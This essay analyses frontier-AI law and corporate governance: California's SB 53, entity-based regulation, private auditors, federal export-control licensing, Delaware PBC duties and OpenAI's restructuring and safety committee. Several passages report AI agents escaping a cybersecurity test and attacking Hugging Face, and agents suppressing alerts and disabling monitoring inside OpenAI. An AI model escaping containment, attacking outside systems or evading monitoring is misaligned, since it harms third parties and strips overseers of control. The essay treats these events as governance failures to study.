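California brought its case against OpenAI, the most prominent enforcement action so far, under general laws rather than SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face by escaped AI agents seems to fall outside SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any at Hugging Face. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that would require casualties or property damage on a far larger scale.

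An incident can also qualify without any injury if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July attack might fit, though OpenAI could reply that it happened during a test, and the definition excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. A later discovery, which the Associated Press found in the complaint, may fit better. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state would still have to show deception and an increased risk of catastrophe, and could then recover at most $1 million per violation.

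California's frontier AI statute is narrow partly by design. According to the legislature's analysis, lawmakers limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. They also removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosures, so only the state receives summaries of them. California could reach OpenAI more easily through general laws with no thresholds than through this statute.

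### The case for regulating the developer instead of the model

The state definition combines two ideas about what a law should target: the model, through the 10²⁶ threshold, and the company, through the revenue threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that lawmakers should rely mainly on the company. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office shortly after writing the paper. Under their approach, which they call entity-based regulation, a developer's features determine whether the law covers it, and the rules then apply to its conduct as a whole.

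They think training compute is a poor measure of danger. Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which worked through a problem before answering and did better when it had more time to compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that month. A threshold based on training compute misses ability that comes from computation during use. It also covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

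Compute is hard to count as well. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and a law must specify whether that compute counts. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning but leaves both cases open, so a company near the threshold can choose the interpretation that exempts it. A law could be based on dangerous abilities instead, but then a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

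Ball and Ramakrishnan have a stronger argument, which is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company can let a rival government steal a training method, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. It can combine a capable agent with a weaker model that knows something dangerous about viruses, when neither would be dangerous alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The Hugging Face attack supports the comparison with banks, because California's complaint is largely about the test environment and the monitoring, which are features of the company.

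Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This would cover a company with $5 billion from investors and no sales, provided it was spending enough of the money on that research. It would also cover a nonprofit that spent $1.1 billion, but not an advertising company that spent $900 million. The trigger is a commercial fact, but it doesn't require developers to change who owns them, who controls them or where their profits go. Lawmakers would decide separately what to require of the developers covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, without endorsing any point on it. One intermediate possibility is to require a chief risk officer who reports to the board,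 which would regulate the company's internal organisation but not its ownership.

The state laws apply to a company because of a model it develops, but many of the duties they impose concern the company's procedures. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this kind of mixture could be a sensible step towards a fuller version of their scheme.

A company that spent $1.6 billion might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing the work between two subsidiaries that spend $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through the tests of common control in banking law, and that the split would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. The affiliate rule in the state laws addresses such splits directly, at least for revenue. A company may find it easier to disguise what it spent the money on. Sales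 appear in its accounts, but outsiders can't readily tell how much of an engineer's salary went on "covered" research.

Small developers with dangerous models are a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based rules would not be enough if the ability to help make biological weapons spread to many cheap models. They suggest a second set of rules if only a manageable number of firms had such models. If more firms had them, they see few options besides investing heavily in defences or restricting the ownership and use of powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty. New York's original RAISE Act would have covered part of this gap, because it reached some models made by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. The governor then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of its text with California's, according to MultiState's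 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and the compromise defines frontier models by training compute alone.

Regulation can also entrench large firms, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. A high threshold reduces this danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the exemption of startups as an advantage of their scheme. For a company spending $1 billion a year, the cost of writing a framework and hiring an auditor is small. Inspection on the nuclear model would be a heavier burden, and might well discourage a challenger from growing past the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger looks better than the states' revenue test at finding developers who can build dangerous models, though it is harder to check and, like the revenue test, would miss a small company that builds one cheaply.

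### Private regulators that developers choose

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, private auditors check large developers every year. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good the developer's internal controls are.

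These rules remove the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor still wants to be hired again next year. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so an auditor might have four of them as clients. If the four paid equal fees, the auditor would lose a quarter of its income from them by offending one.

Some proposals would give private bodies a larger role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make participation voluntary. Developers certified by a private body would gain protection from lawsuits over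 their customers' misuse of a model.

Both schemes are meant to get expertise that governments lack, but they add a second company with a profit motive. A private regulator that competes for clients can win them by charging less and working faster, or by being lenient. The government's main defence is to withdraw a lenient regulator's licence, but recognising lenience takes some of the expertise the government lacks. Developers at least can't opt out of Hadfield and Clark's version, whereas under Ball's a developer joins only if the legal protection is worth more to it than the trouble of certification. That depends on how much it stands to lose in court.

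California adopted a voluntary scheme on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state will give credentials to independent verification organisations. Developers need not hire one, but an audit can help to reduce their liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register first. These auditors may not have an interest that would impair their objectivity, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past year. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up the scheme and raised the possibility of stationing verifiers inside frontier companies. Verifiers stationed there would see more, but the state would still have to decide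 who pays for the placements.

### Federal control without a federal statute

Congress has passed no comparable law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* called the three state laws a de facto national framework and described federal legislation as unlikely in the near term. In December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. Leading AI executives met him in September 2026 and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since outlined a stricter federal law.

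The executive branch has nevertheless held back models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that this amounts to licensing in practice.

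Export controls apply to technology regardless of the seller's corporate form, so Anthropic's public-benefit status didn't exempt it. They can also cost a developer far more than a state fine. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $120 million a day over the first nine months of 2026. If the withdrawal cost it a tenth of its sales for 19 days, it lost more than $200 million, which is more than 200 times the maximum SB 53 fine for one violation.

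This makes the federal government the country's strongest enforcer, but its rules are the least settled. A company can tell from SB 53 whether the law covers it and what it has to publish. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Without published criteria, a developer can't know in advance which test result would delay its launch, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat one company more leniently because of who owns it.

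## The case for building safety duties into corporate form

OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, and California took four months to sue. Officials will usually know less about a new model than the people who built it, and they will usually learn of problems later. Supporters of building safety duties into corporate form conclude that the law should focus on the people who decide whether to launch a model. It should give them a legal reason to put safety ahead of returns, and enough authority to do so when investors object.

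An inspector can check that a developer completed its three weeks of cybersecurity testing. But the developer's own staff and directors still judge the results, and if they are looking for a reason to finish on time, a law requiring the test may not help much.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) argued along these lines in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They asked whether corporate governance could evolve so that AI develops safely, and presented Anthropic's trust as one answer. They had served as the company's outside counsel, so they were not neutral. Anthropic claims less for its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC), saying that the law lets its board weigh the company's mission alongside stockholders' financial interests. Delaware's statute does allow this, but it requires little of directors in return.

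### What Delaware's statute requires

Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider employees, customers or the public only to raise the company's long-term value for stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance stockholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter does not specify how much weight each should get.

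The statute also contains a safe harbour: a court must treat directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

So a PBC's board could delay the launch for three weeks, or cancel it, even if shareholders would never recover the lost sales. It could also read the safety team's warning, discuss it and launch on the first of the month anyway. The safe harbour would probably protect either decision. The form removes a legal obstacle for directors who want to be careful, but it puts little pressure on the others.

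Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but its courts did not rule on the duties of PBC directors until 29 July 2026. The case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower was running short of the $17 million in cash that its debt agreements required it to hold. Two existing lenders offered new money in a deal that would let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 a share in the company's last funding round. Conversion would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and a separate agreement let them name a majority of the board.

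Other shareholders sued the three directors who had approved the deal, arguing that they had not searched hard enough for a better one. Delaware's *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, requires directors of an ordinary company to seek the best price for shareholders when they sell control of it. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule cannot govern PBC directors, because the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. He then dismissed the case under the safe harbour. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the shareholders had challenged only the search for a better price, and never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the public benefit or the other people affected.

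The ruling gives supporters of the PBC form something concrete to cite. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could probably have turned down Musk's offer, which Gadinis thought an ordinary board had to accept. A frontier developer's board could likewise refuse to sell to a richer but less careful rival. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that an informed and disinterested PBC board should have significant protection and flexibility.

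The facts of the MPower case are less encouraging, because the directors used their discretion to give control to two lenders when the company needed cash. A developer that couldn't pay for its computing might do the same. The corporate form may not have changed the lawsuit's result either. Greco and Guarnera quote the judge as saying that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim under a different safe harbour, which also protects directors of ordinary Delaware corporations.

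### Who can sue, and how a company can leave

Hugging Face could not sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for giving too little weight to Hugging Face's interests. Under the statute, directors do not owe a person a duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. The statute gives the state attorney general no role in enforcing the directors' duty to balance competing interests. Only shareholders who together hold enough stock can sue to enforce it.

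At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when trading began, so its listing cut the requirement from about $40 billion of stock to $2 million. A pension fund or a moderately rich campaigner could easily meet that requirement. But a campaigner couldn't buy shares after a reckless launch and then sue over it, because someone who sues on a Delaware company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the directors made the decision.

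Such a plaintiff would still have to overcome the safe harbour. Owning stock in the company does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, so a director with $100 million in shares can vote for an early launch and still count as disinterested. Damages would also be rare. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the PBC statute, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the three interests has committed neither disloyalty nor bad faith, unless the charter says otherwise.

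The reporting duty is also light. At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement of how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company doesn't have to make the statement public unless its charter or bylaws require it. A frontier developer could release several models between statements.

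Much also depends on how the charter states the company's purpose. xAI's was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to Fast Company's *Don’t be fooled by AI companies’ ‘ethics washing’*. It's hard to think of a launch that would clearly violate this. Anthropic's purpose, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, is more specific to AI but lets the board decide what "responsible" means. Cooley warns companies that a vague or aspirational purpose makes it harder to show whose interests the directors considered and why.

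The statute allows a stricter charter, which could name a specific public benefit, such as preventing the company's models from attacking other people's computers. The charter could also treat a failure to balance interests as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages, and require public reports and outside certification. A legislature that wanted to use the PBC form for safety could make these options compulsory for frontier developers. This seems a good answer to the complaint about vagueness, although only shareholders would be able to sue unless the legislature changed that too.

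A company can also give up PBC status. Until 2020, Delaware required a supermajority of shareholders to approve a move into or out of it. Shareholders who objected had appraisal rights, which let them have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out. Cooley reports that the state abolished both rules to make the form easier to adopt. The change also made the form easier to leave, presumably by the ordinary vote for amending a charter. A majority of shareholders could therefore remove the balancing duty just when it became expensive, unless some other person or agreement prevented it.

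### Limits on what investors can earn

A nonprofit's obligations are stricter than those of a public benefit corporation (PBC). No part of the net earnings of a charity of OpenAI's type may benefit a private shareholder or individual, a basic rule quoted in a coalition letter on OpenAI's conversion (San Francisco Foundation, 2025). The attorney general can enforce this rule on the public's behalf, whereas the PBC statute gives the public no such representative. Delaware also forbids a nonprofit from merging with a PBC, though a nonprofit can own shares in one, as the OpenAI Foundation does.

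The ban on private benefit keeps out investors, so OpenAI compromised in 2019 by letting them profit up to a limit through its for-profit arm. They could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The coalition questioned whether this complied with the ban, since investors could take their full return before the nonprofit received anything.

A cap on investors' returns affects safety mainly by making long-shot gambles less attractive. Suppose a reckless strategy has a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, an investor expects to get back ten times the investment on average. With a cap of 100 times, the investor expects only to break even, so the gamble is no longer worth taking. But a cap makes almost no difference to an ordinary decision, such as whether to delay a release for three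 weeks of testing. Under the same cap, someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and until the payments reached that total, they would lose as much from a delay as they would without a cap. A cap of two or three times the investment would take effect sooner, but fewer people would invest.

The nonprofit has a financial reason to enforce a cap on investors' returns, because it receives any returns above it, and an attorney general can sue if the nonprofit gives up that right for less than it is worth. However, the parties can renegotiate the cap. OpenAI removed its caps in its October 2025 conversion, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware had agreed not to oppose.

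A windfall clause puts the limit on the company's profits instead of on each investor's return. The company promises in advance to give away part of any profit above a very high level. If it promised half of its annual profit above $500 billion, for example, it would owe nothing on a profit of $400 billion and $50 billion on a profit of $600 billion. A company gives up little by making this promise while its profits are far below the threshold, which is the main practical argument for asking early. Anthropic had an operating loss for the first nine months of 2026, so it would owe nothing for now under any such clause.

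A windfall clause is mainly a way to share the gains from AI. It could make winning a race slightly less valuable, but a developer deciding whether to cut a test short is rarely thinking about profits large enough to trigger it. The clause also needs someone who can enforce it. If the company signs a contract with a named charity, the charity can sue for the money. If the company only publishes the promise, or puts it in a charter that shareholders can amend, its owners may be able to cancel it when the profits arrive.

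### Protecting the people who say no

Financial pressure may keep directors from waiting even when they have a legal right to do so. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argued that Anthropic's listing would give it a powerful incentive against any pause. The company would have to answer to public shareholders every quarter, and it reportedly could not cancel about 80% of the computing commitments in its draft prospectus. OpenAI's directors faced a similar problem in 2023, when nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned.

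Companies have rarely given anyone the power to overrule investors for the sake of a mission. Fortune (2026), reporting on *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counted only three for-profit companies that had ever done so. One ended in "spectacular failure", another had already melted down once, and the third had just filed for a stock market listing. Three companies are too few to establish a failure rate, but there is no long record of success either.

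Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and found that their unusual structures still had conflicts common on conventional boards. They took the departure of OpenAI's safety researchers in 2024 as a sign that placing a nonprofit above a for-profit company had not worked. They propose amending state corporate law to require every AI startup to have an AI Safety Committee on its board.

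The committee would have three members, all independent directors with expertise in AI safety. It would track the technology's risks with help from experts inside and outside the company, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and hold managers to the framework. Fan and Nguyen modelled it on the audit, nominating and compensation committees of listed companies. They acknowledge that the rule would cost startups money they would rather spend on building models, but they think the danger justifies the expense.

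A compulsory committee would address the failure that *Marchand* exposed at Blue Bell, because directors could hardly claim that bad news had no way to reach them. But the proposal assigns no public official to check the committee's work, so enforcement would presumably fall to shareholders. The full board could also reject the committee's advice. The rule covers only startups, so lawmakers would have to widen it to reach Google and Meta. Every state where a developer might incorporate would also have to adopt it.

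Investors could still influence the committee. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms usually take seats on a startup's board and often hold most of its votes. They suggest listing candidates for the safety committee on the website of the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body. That might help startups find experts, but an expert who wanted several such posts would have a reason not to annoy investors, so it would be better for a public body to keep the list.

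In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) argues that an independent board isn't enough, because directors depend on staff to tell them what is wrong. His example is OpenAI in October 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and they rotated every year. The group could dismiss a danger the team had found and recommend doing nothing. Directors therefore relied on the chief executive's own appointees for the information they needed to check the chief executive's decisions.

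Caputo would borrow protections from independent government agencies such as the US Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can dismiss them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest on government securities instead of money from Congress. A developer could similarly protect its safety staff from dismissal, require the board to approve their appointments, and set aside funds for them that don't depend on the company's growth. Testers could then ask for three more weeks of testing without risking their jobs or budgets.

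This is the most practical of the proposals, because it deals with how a warning gets from the person who finds a problem to the person who can stop the launch. It would slow some decisions, as Caputo admits, and safety staff can be wrong or overcautious. He would have the board enforce the arrangement by giving the safety teams their authority and making sure they did their jobs. If investors replaced the board, the new one could therefore weaken the arrangement. Caputo says developers would still need some external regulation.

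California may turn one part of this idea into law. State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish what they spend and have that spending independently verified, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). This would protect safety budgets from hurried managers, whatever the company's legal form. But the verifiers would have to decide what counts as safety research, and a developer could relabel work it already planned to do.

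### Attempts to write form into law

No bill or ballot measure from 2025 or 2026 appears to require frontier AI developers to adopt a particular corporate form. Frazier's federal charter remains a scholar's proposal. The closest attempt was California's Initiative 25-0033, which Alexander Oldham, a private citizen, filed in December 2025.

The initiative would have created a seven-member commission to regulate large AI companies that were already PBCs or nonprofits. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026), each company would have submitted a plan for keeping its public-benefit promises and ensuring safety. The commission could have approved or rejected the plan, overseen some of the company's governance and major financial transactions, and issued emergency orders. The California Attorney General's *Initiative 25-0033* (2026) adds that companies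 would have needed the commission's approval before substantially expanding what their AI could do.

The proposal would have filled most of the gaps in PBC enforcement. Penalties would have started at 5% of annual gross revenue and could have reached 100% for violations a company left uncorrected. Executives who knowingly broke the rules could have owed up to $10 million per violation, and a broad group of individuals could have sued. An annual levy of 1% to 2% of each company's California revenue would have paid for the commission.

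But the initiative applied only to companies that had chosen a public-benefit or nonprofit form, so a company could have escaped it by converting to another form. The attorney general's summary also describes the companies as incorporated under California law, which might have excluded Anthropic and OpenAI Group. The state cleared Oldham's initiative for signature gathering on 4 February 2026, but it never reached voters. Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* records its withdrawal on 26 February.

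Oldham's second initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), avoided this problem because it would apply regardless of a company's legal form. It would cover a developer that had enough research staff in California, had a sufficiently capable system, and met two of six tests of scale, such as a valuation above $10 billion or more than $500 million of yearly AI research spending. It counts anyone who owns more than 5% of the company as a "covered executive", so it would reach some owners personally without prescribing the company's structure.

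The mother of a former OpenAI employee and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity proposed another initiative, which would create a state board with power to reverse nonprofit conversions as far back as January 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025). Assets that a charitable research organisation held or transferred would have to keep serving their original charitable purpose. Such a rule would make nonprofit status a more credible promise, but it might discourage founders from choosing that status.

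The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, takes a milder approach to governance. It would require large developers to explain in their safety frameworks which internal governance practices ensure that they follow those frameworks. Licensed outside organisations would assess the governance of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. The bill's framework requirements don't prescribe a corporate form, but an assessor could still find that a developer's safety team had too little independence, which would bring Caputo's concern under outside scrutiny.

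### Whether the form helps companies avoid regulation

Fast Company raised the possibility that benefit-corporation status is "ethics washing", which hides bad behaviour and may help a company avoid stricter government oversight. Lawmakers might not regulate safety if they believed a mission-minded board would take care of it, even though Delaware's statute gives them little reason to believe that.

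There is some evidence that companies argue this way. Caputo writes that OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley responded to California's SB 1047 in 2024 by arguing for self-regulation or for waiting for Congress, and that Governor Newsom vetoed the bill partly because of such claims. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time. But companies without public-benefit status can make the same argument, and lawmakers have not exempted PBCs from the state laws passed since.

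Both main PBC developers now support some binding federal rules. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act's mandatory independent audits, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has gone further and drafted its own bill. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access, and would let the government block a release that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. A company that wanted its corporate form to replace regulation would be unlikely to offer the government that power.

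But OpenAI has also lobbied to limit developers' liability, supporting Illinois Senate Bill 3444 in 2026. According to PPC Land, the bill would protect frontier developers from civil liability when someone uses their models to cause catastrophic harm, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. It would weaken one of the few ways in which victims, who have no rights under PBC law, can recover damages from a developer. Companies of every form lobby for limits on their liability, so OpenAI's support for the bill is poor evidence that PBC status made it resist regulation, but it does suggest that lawmakers shouldn't rely on that status to make a company welcome regulation.

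## The safety duty in OpenAI's restructuring agreement

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to accept a stricter duty than Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations (PBCs) imposes. The directors of its operating company, OpenAI Group, may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety or security. This is the clearest case so far of a state imposing a safety duty on an AI developer through the people who control it.

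### How OpenAI came to need the states' consent

In a letter defending its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its founders set it up as a charity in 2015 because they thought that form would serve its mission best. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The charity kept control of the capped-profit arm it created in 2019, whose operating agreement put the mission above all else, according to Not For Private Gain, the campaign against the later restructuring.

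The charity's directors used that control to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but investors and staff forced his return. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least that month.

In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it converted to a more traditional company with no caps on profit, according to The Fletcher School. That December OpenAI announced a conversion plan in which a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the charity would hold a minority stake and fund work in health care, education and science.

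Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 the company agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Five more months of negotiation produced the restructuring agreements.

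### Why the states had this power

The attorneys general of California and Delaware were acting under charity law, not a law about AI. California's attorney general is responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that operate there. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. Either could have gone to court to argue that the conversion would harm the charity, but both agreed not to object in return for OpenAI's commitments.

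A state's power to protect charitable assets doesn't extend to a developer that was never a charity. Meta could reorganise its AI division without asking Bonta, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't give a state this power either. The states could bargain with OpenAI because its founders had set it up as a charity ten years earlier, regardless of how dangerous its models were in 2025.

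### What the directors may consider

The central clause of the agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) requires OpenAI Group's board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware secured the same commitment. The duty must be written into the certificate of incorporation, the document that created the company, which makes it part of the company's own governing rules as well as a promise to two states.

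Suppose the board has to decide whether to delay a launch by three weeks so that a cybersecurity test can finish. An ordinary PBC's board could consider the lost sales, but OpenAI Group's is not allowed to. A director could still argue that launching on time serves the mission better, because a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead or because revenue pays for safety research. OpenAI made a broader argument of this kind in its letter to Bonta, describing its changes of structure as a way to pursue the mission against intense competition from for-profit companies. A court would struggle to tell such reasoning from concern for the share price, since both lead to the same launch date.

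The agreement doesn't define "safety and security issues", except to include everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regretted that the duty does not explicitly extend to other decisions in which money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. A promise to deliver a model by a set date might not count as a safety issue, even though it would put pressure on the safety decision that followed. The clause also binds only directors, not the engineers who run tests or the managers who schedule them.

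OpenAI Group must publish the OpenAI Charter and use its principles to carry out the mission. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain casts doubt on whether it legally binds the company.

### Who chooses the directors

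The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with an exception for acquisitions, create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

Other shareholders can also remove directors with two-thirds of the vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's ordinary shares made up 26% of the company when the restructuring closed. If each share has one vote, removing a director the Foundation supports would therefore take about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, and the Foundation would then appoint the replacement. Investors could still put pressure on a director who delayed too many launches, but they couldn't easily take over the board.

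The Foundation could give up control voluntarily. Its powers last only as long as it holds the special stock, and the agreement lets its own board decide whether to keep that stock. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but it doesn't need the state's permission. Attorney General Rob Bonta would have that time to persuade the directors or ask a court to stop them.

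### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may attend all of that board's meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly receive. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and a contract must give it an effective right to approve the company's safety and security actions. It can require precautions, up to and including halting a release.

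Kolter's committee can hold back a model even when it falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, for example if the committee thinks the framework's tests are poor. This goes further than California's SB 53, which holds a large developer only to its own framework and gives no state official a comparable power.

A September 2024 board resolution and the contract between the Foundation and the company detail the committee's authority, but neither is public. It is also unclear how far the committee's approval right covers work done before a release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, when nobody was asking the committee to approve a launch. The committee could presumably have demanded a more secure test environment, but only if someone had told it about the problem in time.

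### What the attorneys general can see

Senior managers of OpenAI Group must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available to meet them twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review a proposed change of control or mission. Disputes about the agreement go to San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

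These terms give the state far more contact with OpenAI's leaders than it has under the PBC statute, but they are better suited to detecting a change in how the company is governed than a dangerous test. The agreement doesn't entitle California to examine a model, see a test result before launch or hear about an incident when it happens, and it sets no fines. To enforce the directors' duty, Bonta would probably have to prove what they were considering when they made, or failed to make, a decision. His November 2026 suit avoids having to prove this by relying on general laws instead.

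### The first year

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony of 12 May 2026. He said that it had twice formally requested delays to models, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony in a clause-by-clause review of OpenAI's compliance and calls the testimony encouraging. Kolter's account is also some evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values on the company. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no such evidence.

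This evidence is thin, though, because the testimony does not identify the models or how long they were delayed. The committee predates the agreement, so one or both requests may too. Kolter described requests for a delay, and neither he nor the campaigners mention a model that the committee stopped permanently. According to Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the committee also has the final say on releases such as Astra, which OpenAI launched in early September. The committee therefore presumably approved Astra, which OpenAI had judged to have critical cyber capabilities, but any requests it made beforehand are not public.

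Not For Private Gain says OpenAI may be in breach of the mission-only duty, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity by agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, before the attack. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on those evaluations.

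These were bad decisions, but it's harder to show that they broke this clause, which limits what directors may consider. There is no public evidence that the board or the committee knew about the earlier escapes. If they knew and put the schedule first, they breached the duty. If nobody told them, the duty could not have affected their decisions. That is arguably a more serious weakness, because the same failure could recur under directors who cared only about the mission. OpenAI says the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

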